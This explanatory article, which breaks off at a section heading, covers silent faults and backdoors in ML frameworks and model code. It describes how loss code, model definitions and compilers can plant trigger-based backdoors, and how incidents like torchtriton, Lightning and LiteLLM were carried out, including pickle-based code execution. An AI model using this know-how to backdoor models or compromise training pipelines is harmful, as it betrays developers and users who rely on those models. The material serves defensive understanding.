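# Faults and Backdoors in Machine Learning Frameworks and Model Source Code

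## How a training run depends on code written by others

A machine learning framework is a software library, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, that supplies the operations developers use to build and train neural networks. A team typically writes only some of the code for a training run. The rest comes from others and consists of the framework, low-level routines for the chips, a model design copied from a public repository, and many smaller packages. A mistake anywhere in that code can damage the model without stopping the program. Anyone who can change the code can also damage the model deliberately or build in a hidden behaviour.

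### One training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function gives good answers. PyTorch's beginner tutorial *Optimizing Model Parameters* trains a network of about 670,000 weights to sort small pictures of clothing into ten classes, using 60,000 training pictures in batches of 64.

Each group of 64 is a batch. The data loader reads the pictures and stacks them into a tensor, an array of numbers that may have any number of dimensions (here 64 pictures of 28 by 28 pixels). In the forward pass the model definition, which is the source code that says which operations the model applies and in what order, turns that tensor into ten scores per picture. The loss function compares the scores with the correct labels and reduces the comparison to one number, the loss: the higher it is, the worse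 the answers. The framework then works backwards from the loss through every operation and computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved. Last, the optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights:

w ← w − η·g

Here w denotes the weights, g the gradient and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step (0.001 in the tutorial). Other optimisers, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients, but they still overwrite w at the end of each step.

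For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w·x. If w = 1 and the batch holds one example, x = 2, whose correct answer is 6, the prediction is 2, the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16, and the gradient g is 2·(2 − 6)·2 = −16. With a learning rate η of 0.05, the update w − η·g gives w = 1.8, and the squared error falls to 5.76. If the optimiser's code had the wrong sign and computed w + η·g, w would be 0.2 and the squared error would rise to 31.36, but the program would still run to the end.

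The training loop has to clear the old gradients after each update, because PyTorch otherwise adds the new ones to them. A programmer who forgets that line gets no error message. The tutorial repeats the step 938 times for each pass through the data. The network classified 43.1% of the test pictures correctly after one pass and 70.3% after ten, while the average test loss fell from 2.17 to 0.78. People often see only figures like these from a run, and they can't tell from the figures alone whether the network should have reached 75% instead of 70.3%.

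### Who writes the code

The framework supplies the general machinery for loading data, and the team usually writes the part that opens its own files. Model definitions tend to come from outside the team. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways users get them: loading a ready-made model from a hub such as torchhub, copying a definition from GitHub into their own codebase, or downloading a definition together with weights someone else has trained. Few users edit what they load, because even small alterations can change how a model trains.

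The framework supplies the optimiser and simple loss functions, but loss code for harder image and language tasks is often in large open-source repositories. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) found several task-specific loss computations in each of the three PyTorch repositories then most popular on GitHub (fairseq, transformers and fast.ai). They noted that dozens of contributors frequently update code of this kind.

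The framework relies on kernels, low-level routines that each carry out one tensor operation on a particular chip. Chip makers write many of them. NVIDIA's cuDNN library, for example, performs convolutions, the basic operation of many image models. A compiler may work between the framework and the kernels, turning the computation graph, which is the model's sequence of operations stored as data, into a faster program. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) reports that research on wrong results has mostly looked at users' programs and framework libraries and has left compilers understudied. After training, a runtime such as ONNX Runtime can execute the graph without the original source code.

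A package installer brings most of this code onto the machine. When a user asks for one package, the installer also fetches the packages it needs, called dependencies, and then their dependencies. *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (2023) followed these links through PyPI, the public index of Python packages. It counted 3,278 packages in 26,563 versions starting from PyTorch, and 2,567 packages starting from TensorFlow. One popular add-on, torchvision, had 130 other packages depending on it.

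No single layer accounted for most of the problems counted in software that runs finished language models. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reported issues in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs of this type, in which the output was wrong but nothing crashed. It attributed 30.6% of the causes to the serving framework itself, 25.5% to model definitions and their configuration, 24.5% to kernels, and 19.4% to rounding error where the logic had no defect. The proportions may well differ in training code.

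### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, word or token. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's notation, θ is a normal model and θ* is one with a backdoor. On an ordinary input x with correct label y, both models output y (θ(x) = θ*(x) = y). When the trigger t is added to the input, the normal model still outputs y, but the backdoored model outputs a label c chosen by the attacker (θ*(x ⊕ t) = c). Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and an attacker wants it to match that of a normal model. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor does what the attacker wants.

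Langford and colleagues imagine a private road whose owner records licence plates with a camera and a downloaded model. A driver who wants to avoid having their plate recorded has uploaded that model with a backdoor in it. The model reads plates correctly unless there is a sticker beside the plate, which makes it report a wrong number.

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's text example, a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable has a backdoor that makes it classify any review containing a chosen name, such as Ed Wood, as positive. Nobody has to tamper with the input, because a critic who has never heard of the backdoor can trigger it by naming the director.

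Backdoors can come from code as well as from poisoned data, which much of the early research assumed was the source. In data poisoning, the attacker adds mislabelled examples containing a trigger to the training set, and the model learns to associate the trigger with the wrong label. The backdoor is then in the weights, and the owner can remove it by deleting those examples and retraining from scratch. Malicious loss code can create poisoned examples in memory during training, so inspecting the dataset will not reveal them. An architectural backdoor is in the model definition rather than the learned weights, so it can survive retraining from scratch.

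### Accidents, demonstrations and attacks

Accidental faults that crash the program are comparatively easy to notice. A silent fault gives wrong results without a crash or warning; *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) lists wrong outputs and wrong gradients as examples. Silent faults occur even in heavily used code. *TTrace* (2025), a tool that checks training spread over many chips, reproduced 11 known silent bugs from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, NVIDIA's libraries for training large language models, and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. Some of these bugs gave an operation a stale or wrongly scaled tensor, while others made chips exchange results in the wrong order or with the wrong partners.

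The backdoors in loss code, model definitions and compilers that academic papers describe are research demonstrations, in which researchers make malicious changes to their own systems under conditions they choose. These experiments can show that an attack works and how much it affects accuracy or running time, but not how often anyone tries it.

Real attacks appear less often in the literature, and the facts about them are harder to establish. In late 2022, one reached users of PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions published daily, through a compromised dependency. Another came from inside ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who, it said, had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance called rumours of 8,000 affected chips and losses above ten million dollars greatly exaggerated, and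 sued the former intern for 8 million yuan. A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to a Bloomberg report that the Chinese news site ifeng relayed in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance has appealed.

Accounts differ on what he did to the code. He says he had a chatbot write a program that stopped or stalled a colleague's jobs about five times over ten days. Former colleagues responded in October 2026 with a technical report alleging interference from March to July 2024. It describes changes to the optimiser (including the reversed sign in the update rule), to gradient clipping, which caps the size of gradients, and to the sampler that distributes training data to the chips. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which retells the report at length, warns that the report is one side's statement and that the former intern had not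 yet responded to its details. Dale (2026), in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, checked the identities of three people who signed a document with similar allegations and found that two were joint first authors on Goku, one of the projects allegedly harmed. This is stronger evidence that the document is authentic than that each technical claim is true. Neither side describes a trigger, so the alleged interference is sabotage of training rather than a backdoor.

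### What an attacker may control

The US standards institute NIST publishes a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which does not cover accidental flaws. It lists six capabilities that an attacker may have: control of training data, model parameters, test inputs, labels or source code, and the ability to query the model. Source code is a single category that includes any third-party library. That category is too broad for someone defending a training run, because a malicious loss function and a malicious compiler can affect quite different things.

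| Attacker controls | Can read | Can write | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An installed package | Whatever the user's account can reach, including data, weights and passwords | Other files on the machine, including the installed framework | Has to run on the victim's machine; a sandbox narrows its reach |
| Data sampler or augmentation code | Training examples as they pass through | Their order or their content | No direct access to the weights |
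| Loss code | The model, the current batch and its labels | The loss value, and through it the gradients | Cannot apply gradients itself; the attacker never sees the finished model |
| Optimiser | Weights and gradients | The weights | Receives no inputs or labels |
| Model definition | Every input, in training and in use | Intermediate results and the final output | The attacker writes it without knowing the victim's data or learned weights |
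| Compiler or runtime | The computation graph and its weights | The program that actually runs | Matters only if the victim uses that compiler or runtime |

Researchers impose some of these limits on themselves. Ordinary Python code in a loss function or a model file could in principle do anything that a malicious package can, such as overwrite the optimiser. Langford and colleagues rule this out by assuming a careful victim who runs the model in a sandbox, checks the definition for obvious tricks, and deploys only the compiled graph. Their attacker can use only standard operations in an unusual arrangement. A backdoor that works under those restrictions is more worrying than one that needs unrestricted access to the machine, because the usual precautions against malicious software would not stop it.

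These kinds of code also run at different times. Loss code runs only during training, so a reviewer who receives only the finished model will not find it there. The model definition, by contrast, is distributed with the model. A compiler can change the model after the owner has tested it, so users may run a different program from the one that passed the tests.

### Why ordinary tests miss these changes

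Software tests usually compare an output with a known right answer, but nobody knows the right answer for a training run in advance. Weights start from random values and the data arrives in random order, so two untampered runs end with different models. Fixing the seed, the number used to generate a program's random choices, removes only part of the variation. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that results may differ between processors and graphics chips even with identical seeds. One cause is that cuDNN can time several algorithms for the same convolution and keep the fastest, which may vary between runs. Another is that different kernels add numbers in different orders, which changes how the results are rounded. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1.

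Engineers can switch on deterministic versions of many operations, which are usually slower, and then reproduce a run on the same machine with the same release. But PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or even individual commits. An upgrade may introduce faulty or malicious code, and engineers can mistake the resulting changes for ordinary differences between releases.

The tests that do exist can be very loose. In 2020, the tests for the three repositories that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined checked the dimensions of the loss tensor but not its value, so any malicious loss function that returned a single number would pass. Measuring accuracy on ordinary test data is no better at detecting a backdoor, because the attacker has taken care to preserve that accuracy. Comparing the code with a reference design is also of little help. The torchhub version of ResNet18,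 a standard image model, differs from both the design in the original paper and a popular community version, as Langford and colleagues observe, so a user who notices an unfamiliar operation has little reason to suspect anything.

Every team that trains large models has also had bad luck. In the former colleagues' account, as Huxiu relays it, the researcher whose runs failed first spent weeks adjusting the optimiser's settings and checking the storage system. On the larger project, engineers suspected network switches that dropped data and imprecise arithmetic in PyTorch. One machine in a hundred would produce absurd values, then work normally when they tested it alone. Those were sensible places to look, even if the account is wrong about the culprit. A test of the model itself could not have caught 15 of the 18 known silent training errors that *torchtest2* (2026) reviewed. Those 15 included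 data lost in transfers between graphics chips, compiler bugs and faults in distributed training.

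## How malicious code enters through packages and model files

An installed package has wide access to a machine, but an attacker first has to get the malicious code onto it. Between 2022 and 2026, attackers did this by registering a package name that PyTorch had left unregistered, by uploading releases with stolen publishing rights and, in October 2026, by making a project's own release system build the malicious version. Attackers can also use models on public hubs, because some model files can run code as they load.

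### Name confusion: torchtriton

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own package index. Somebody else registered that name on PyPI, where PyTorch had not claimed it. When a user installed a nightly build, pip (Python's standard installer) could find torchtriton in both places, and according to PyTorch, the PyPI copy took precedence. The user got the genuine framework together with a stranger's package, a problem security researchers call dependency confusion.

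Anyone who installed a PyTorch nightly build for Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December may have received the malicious package. PyTorch's maintainers learned of it at about 16:40 GMT on the 30th. They withdrew the nightly packages that depended on torchtriton, switched to a dependency named pytorch-triton, and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Stable releases were unaffected. The malicious code ran only when a program imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so it probably stole data from only some of the machines that installed it.

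The person who uploaded the package later said they had meant no harm and had deleted everything they collected, according to the incident record of Wiz (2022), a cloud security company. Outsiders cannot verify the deletion. The code copied users' SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and a harmless demonstration would not have needed them.

### Build servers: the PyTorch runner weakness

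In August 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan reported that an outsider could have tampered with PyTorch's own releases. Wiz (2024) lists their demonstration as research that ended in responsible disclosure.

Large open-source projects automatically test every proposed change on machines called runners. GitHub, which hosts PyTorch's source code, provides temporary runners, but PyTorch also used its own machines, which persisted between jobs. By default, GitHub required a maintainer to approve test runs only for people who had never contributed before. The two researchers fixed a typo in a documentation file, which made one of them a contributor. They then submitted a draft change whose tests ran their code on three of PyTorch's machines.

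Those machines were permanent, so the code stayed on them after the test finished. The researchers waited for a trusted job to use the same machine and copied its temporary access token. The token gave write access to the repository, and they used it to add Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release as harmless proof. They then obtained two longer-lived tokens, which gave access to more than 93 of the PyTorch organisation's repositories, and a set of Amazon cloud keys that could be used to upload releases.

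PyTorch protected its main branch, the official copy of the source code, by requiring a second person to approve each change. The researchers believed they could use one stolen token to propose a change and another to approve it, though they did not try. This rule offers little protection when one attacker controls both identities, as a real attack on LiteLLM showed three years later.

Meta, which ran the bug bounty programme, told the researchers in October 2023 that it considered the problem mitigated, but they disagreed. Meta paid them $5,500 that December. Earlier in 2023, another researcher, Marcus Young, had run code on one of PyTorch's machines and received $10,000, so PyTorch had already had a warning about its runners.

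### Stolen publishing rights: Lightning

The PyTorch Lightning library supplies a ready-made training loop, so its code runs in the same process as the model, the gradients and the optimiser. On 30 April 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of its `lightning` package, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. The second came 13 minutes after the first, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. The package had more than 11 million downloads a month.

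The timing helped the attacker. Lightning's developers had prepared a genuine version 2.6.2 about six weeks earlier, but it had never reached PyPI, and on 20 April a user had publicly complained that it was missing. Somebody waiting for that release would have had no obvious reason to distrust it. Version 2.6.3 was easier to recognise as fake, because Snyk, a security company, found no version tag, release page or build record for it in the source repository.

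Snyk thinks the simplest explanation is that the attacker stole a long-lived publishing token and uploaded both files directly to PyPI. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* says only that the upload records fit the use of valid credentials outside the normal release process. The records can't show whether those credentials came from a leaked token, a hijacked maintainer account or an infected workstation. On 12 May, the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in the OSV vulnerability database as *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), still described the cause as under investigation.

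Automated scanning by the security company Socket flagged the release within 18 minutes, and PyPI then locked the project to prevent further releases, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. OSV lists the advisory under pytorch-lightning, while Snyk and Safety trace the malicious files to lightning. These are separate packages on PyPI, and pytorch-lightning does not depend on lightning, so searching an old machine for only one name could miss an infected installation.

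Eight days before the Lightning attack, someone took over the account of a maintainer of Xinference, a package for running trained models, and published a version that stole credentials.

### Hijacked release systems: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives applications a single interface to more than 100 language models and can store the access keys for all of them. It does not train models or handle their weights. AI agent frameworks and similar tools often install it as a dependency, so it can be on a machine whose owner did not choose to install it. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026, and the company has explained in detail how they did it.

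The first attack, on 24 March, came through a security scanner. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, a program that searches software for known vulnerabilities, without specifying which version to download, and attackers had compromised Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that all the build steps shared one environment, which permanently held the passwords for publishing releases. Dholakia and Jaff, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, believe the compromised scanner read those passwords during a routine check. The attackers then uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI without changing the source code on GitHub, so a reviewer reading that code would have found nothing wrong.

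LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because its staff quarantined the versions and the first user complaint arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM itself advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check their machines.

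People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM's normal rate was around 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of installations took the newest version available. There must be fewer victims than downloads, since an automated build may install the same package many times a day. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the whole program, were not affected because its makers had specified an exact version of every dependency.

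After March the company separated the stages of its build system, began replacing permanent passwords with short-lived ones and started signing its releases. These changes did not stop the second attack. On 21 October the company's own pipeline, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace this attack to 27 May, when the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed its keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the tool. The tool needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and the token it held belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker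 control of every repository.

With that access, the attacker ran jobs that collected more credentials, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch the package from a malicious repository by submitting an ordinary change for approval. The project's strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off.

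The one remaining control normally required an engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers publish, so that bug fixes would go out faster. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the original rule anyway, so the relaxed rule is not to blame for the whole attack. The attacker probably preferred the two engineers' tokens because they left fewer suspicious log entries. Signatures did not protect users, because the correct system had signed the malicious release.

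Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC and in Docker images from 11:46 to 14:20, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. The Docker images stayed up longer because it was early morning in California and the company had to wake the people who could remove them. The post also repeats LiteLLM's first theory, that the attacker found a token in the logs of an exposed internal server. Jensen and Wang replaced this theory with the master key explanation later the same day, and they warn that several of the company's early updates were wrong.

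Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October version.

### Why loading a model can run code

A user who avoids every malicious package can still run an attacker's code by opening a model. For years PyTorch users have saved most of their models with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file is a short program for a very simple virtual machine. Some of its instructions supply numbers or text, and others look up a Python function by name and call it with those values.

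Pickle needs those calls to rebuild anything more complicated than a list of numbers. To restore a tensor, for example, the file names a PyTorch function and gives it the stored values and the tensor's shape. Suppose a file supplies 2 and 3, looks up a function called "add", and calls it on them. Loading the file produces 5. If an attacker replaces "add" with the name of a function that deletes folders, and the numbers with a folder's name, loading the file deletes that folder.

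The call happens during loading, before the user can examine the result. The same file can also contain good weights, so the model may work normally afterwards and pass every accuracy test. Python's documentation tells users to unpickle only data they trust. Training runs are also exposed, because engineers regularly save checkpoints of the weights and optimiser state and load them again to resume after a failure.

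Safetensors, a format from the company Hugging Face, avoids the problem by leaving no place for instructions. The first 8 bytes of a file give the length of the header, which lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the positions where its data starts and ends. The rest of the file is the data. A tensor of 2 rows and 3 columns in 32-bit numbers occupies 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes, so its entry might point to positions 0 to 24. The loader copies those bytes into memory and never looks up a function. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library in 2023 and found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

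Safetensors does not make the weights themselves trustworthy, because the file still stores any backdoor the model learned from poisoned data. Converting an older model also means opening the original pickle file. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated that a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's public conversion service when the service opened it. An attacker could then have used the service's official account to propose altered models to other people's repositories.

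### Restricted loading and its flaws

PyTorch has a second defence for people who still have pickle files. When the weights_only option is on, the loader accepts only a short list of functions and types, mainly those needed to rebuild tensors and ordinary containers such as lists and dictionaries. It rejects any file that refers to anything else. PyTorch introduced the option in 2022 but left it off by default until version 2.6, released in January 2025.

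Some legitimate models need functions that are not on the list. The user then has to add those functions by name or switch the protection off, and switching it off is easier. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restrictive loaders could not open 15% of these pickle models. Users of the models that would not open had a practical reason to disable the protection.

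In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a crafted file run code even when users had followed the standard advice and switched on weights_only. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) PyTorch's loading function also accepted files in TorchScript, a format that stores a model's computation along with its weights, and passed them to a separate loader that did not apply the weights_only restriction. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6 fixed it by refusing to open TorchScript files while weights_only is on.

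Keras is a library for building neural networks that works with TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX. A Keras model file contains a configuration that describes the layers, and the loader reads it to rebuild the model. Keras's safe mode, which is on by default, is meant to reject configurations containing arbitrary code. Through CVE-2025-1550, a vulnerability made public in March 2025, an attacker could edit the configuration to name any Python module and function, along with its arguments, and the loader would call that function even in safe mode.

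Keras 3.9 restricted which modules a configuration could name. Researchers at the software company JFrog then found that an attacker could still use functions inside Keras itself, such as one that downloads files. Keras 3.11 fixed this second flaw, CVE-2025-8747. This history shows how hard it is to make a loader safe by blocking dangerous functions when a file can still specify which functions to call. Formats like safetensors do not need such blocking because their files cannot name functions.

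### Model repositories that include source code

Weights need code that defines the model. For common designs, that code is already in the user's copy of transformers, Hugging Face's main library. For newer or unusual designs, the model's repository may contain its own Python files. The library runs those files only if the user agrees, usually by setting the option trust_remote_code to true.

With that option, the library downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with all the user's permissions, as if the user had installed a package. Loading the weights from safetensors doesn't prevent this, because the code is in other files. Reading the code once isn't enough either, because the repository's owner can change it at any time, and the library may fetch the newer version on the next load unless the user specifies a revision. Even a model definition that doesn't harm the user's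 machine may contain an architectural backdoor, which affects only the model's answers.

### How many unsafe files are on model hubs

Published counts vary widely because they measure different things. By April 2025, Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face's hub, had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported about 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each model has one repository, that is less than 4% of the repositories. Most of these findings are not attacks, because a scanner raises an alert when a file refers to a function that weights alone would not need, and researchers often save such functions for innocent reasons.

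JFrog looked for files that would do real harm and in early 2024 found about 100. One opened a connection that let a stranger control the user's machine. Some may have been security researchers' experiments. The true number of malicious models on the hub is probably much closer to JFrog's figure than to Protect AI's, although any count misses the files that scanners fail to recognise.

Scanners miss some malicious model files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanner had passed as safe. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way and left the pickle program broken partway through. The scanner could not process a broken file properly, but Python carries out pickle instructions one at a time, so the malicious part ran before the loader reached the error.

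### Memory errors in operators

Attackers can also use crafted data to exploit the framework's compiled code. Kernels and many file readers are written in C++, which does not automatically check that a program stays within its allocated memory. Suppose an operation fetches a value from a four-value tensor, at a position given by a second tensor. If the code doesn't check that position, a request for position 10 reads memory beyond the tensor. An operation that writes to an unchecked position can damage other data, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program.

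TensorFlow's maintainers have published hundreds of security advisories, many of them about operators that failed to check a shape or an index. In CVE-2023-25668, for example, an operation that converts numbers to lower precision could read memory outside its tensor. According to the advisory, this could cause a crash or let an attacker run code. TensorFlow 2.12 and 2.11.1 fixed the fault. PyTorch 2.2 fixed a comparable one, CVE-2024-31584, in the code that reads model files for mobile devices.

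These memory errors usually cause a crash, and exploiting one to control the program reliably takes far more work than making a malicious pickle file. The errors matter most for services that accept models or raw tensors from strangers. Even without a memory error, a TensorFlow computation graph can include operations that read and write files. TensorFlow's security policy therefore tells users to treat a model as a program.

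### What the malicious code did

The package attacks had much the same aim, although the code ran at different moments.

| Package | When the code ran | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | When a program imported it | Sent away system details, environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | When a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code; with version 1.82.8, also whenever Python started | Collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets |
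| Xinference, April 2026 | When a program imported it | Stole credentials |
| Lightning, April 2026 | When a program imported it | Stole credentials and used them to publish malicious versions of other projects |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Whenever Python started | Stole credentials and loaded tools for running further code remotely |

The malicious code in the October version of LiteLLM ran even when the user started an unrelated program. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, attribute this to hooks that Python processes at startup. LiteLLM also lists a startup file in version 1.82.8, the later of the two March releases. A training job in the same Python environment as either version would therefore have run the malicious code.

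Martin, citing Wiz's analysis, reported that within about four and a half hours of the October upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen accounts like these to run AI services at the owner's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach connected with the release.

PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers' machines and attackers use them to compromise more projects. The March attackers, for example, also published malicious versions of telnyx, a package unrelated to machine learning, and these versions stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. On 11 May 2026, researchers found another campaign that had reached more than 170 JavaScript packages and two PyPI packages, including mistralai, the client library of the French model developer Mistral. Australian police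 have charged two men they suspect of belonging to the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM.

In an earlier attack, in December 2024, attackers abused the build system of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, to publish malicious releases that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

None of the published accounts of these package attacks describes a change to a victim's training run or to a model's behaviour. The same is true of the malicious model files that JFrog and ReversingLabs found, which gave attackers access to the machine. The interference at ByteDance did affect training, but the company blamed an intern who already had access to its systems, and no outside package was involved.

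In a 2023 demonstration, the French company Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a misspelt version of the original developer's name. The demonstration relied on name confusion and altered weights, without any malicious code.

The lack of reported cases is decent evidence that attackers have so far preferred to steal credentials, which they can use or sell within hours. It is weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with a model, because investigators of these incidents searched for stolen secrets and malicious files. Maintainers advised victims to replace passwords and rebuild machines, but not to compare the weights of models trained during the exposure with those from a clean run. The Lightning code ran inside programs that train models, so it could have changed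 the weights directly.

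## Optimiser faults that stop weights from updating

A fault in the optimiser can stop weights from updating even when their gradients are correct. In the best-documented case, a fault in PyTorch's code for Apple chips froze half of a small network while the other half kept learning. The network used the Adam optimiser, whose equations make the fault easier to follow.

### How Adam updates a weight

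Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) attributes Adam's wide adoption to its default settings, which work well on many kinds of problem.

For each weight w, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Both start at 0. At step t, with gradient g, it computes:

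m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

w ← w − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate η of 0.001.

If a weight's gradients alternate between +10 and −10, they nearly cancel in m but all add to v, so the weight takes small steps. If they all have the same sign, m̂ and √v̂ are about equal in size and the weight moves by about η. Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 doesn't change the step size, because m̂ and √v̂ grow by the same factor. Small gradients are therefore unlikely to be the reason Adam fails to move a weight, unless they are close to ε.

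The third and fourth equations are the bias correction. After t steps, v is (1 − β₂) times a sum of past squared gradients, each multiplied by β₂ once for every step since. If the squared gradients stay around the same size, v is only a fraction 1 − β₂ᵗ of their true average. With β₂ = 0.999, that is 0.1% after the first step and about 63% after 1,000. Dividing v by 1 − β₂ᵗ corrects this.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A weight that has never had a gradient has m = 0 and v = 0, so its step is 0 / (0 + ε) = 0 and it correctly stays unchanged.

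PyTorch carries out most of this with in-place operations, which overwrite an existing tensor instead of creating a new one. Their names end in an underscore. Debian's copy of *adam.py*, from PyTorch 2.6, has them in this order:

| Purpose | Calculation | PyTorch operation |
|---|---|---|
| Update the average gradient | m ← m + (1 − β₁)·(g − m) | `lerp_` |
| Shrink the old average of squares | v ← β₂·v | `mul_` |
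| Add the new square | v ← v + (1 − β₂)·g² | `addcmul_` |
| Prepare the denominator | d = √v / √(1 − β₂ᵗ) + ε | `sqrt`, a division and `add_`, on a temporary tensor |
| Change the weight | w ← w − (η / (1 − β₁ᵗ))·m / d | `addcdiv_` |

PyTorch also has two faster versions of Adam that handle many tensors together. According to a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adam*, the "fused" version is off by default to give it time to mature, even though it is typically faster. A fault in one version's kernels does not necessarily affect the others.

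### One lost write, two outcomes

Suppose a weight has gradient g = 0.1 at the first step, with the usual settings. Then m becomes 0.01 and v becomes 0.00001, and the bias correction raises them to 0.1 and 0.01. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the step is 0.001 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 10⁻⁸), or almost exactly 0.001.

If `addcdiv_` calculates the update but the result never reaches the weight's memory, the weight does not change at that step or any later one.

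If only the result of `addcmul_` is lost, v stays at 0 and the denominator shrinks to ε. The step is then 0.001 × 0.1 / 10⁻⁸ = 10,000. Kingma and Ba derive an upper limit of about 3.2 times η, or 0.0032, for a correct step at these settings, so the faulty step is about three million times that limit.

The same kind of fault can therefore freeze a layer or destroy it, depending on which write it affects. A frozen layer is much easier to miss than a destroyed one, which people notice almost at once because the loss jumps or becomes NaN (an undefined result).

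### How a tensor sits in memory

Computer memory is one long sequence of positions, so a framework has to record how a table of numbers maps onto it. PyTorch normally stores a tensor with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. It also stores two strides, 3 and 1, which are how many positions it moves forward in memory to reach the next row and the next column. The tensor is contiguous because reading it row by row follows the order in memory.

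Transposing it gives the rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). PyTorch does this by swapping the strides to 1 and 3 without moving any numbers, which is nearly instant even for a huge tensor. The 1 and 4 in the first row are still three positions apart in memory, so the transposed tensor is non-contiguous.

A program can handle such a tensor by following the strides or by copying the numbers into a contiguous temporary tensor. If it copies a tensor it is supposed to change, it has to copy the results back. Suppose an operation should add 10 to every number in the transposed tensor. It copies 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6 into temporary memory and correctly produces 11, 14, 12, 15, 13, 16. If it then discards the temporary memory without copying the results back, the original tensor still contains 1 to 6, and the program reports no error.

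### The encoder that froze

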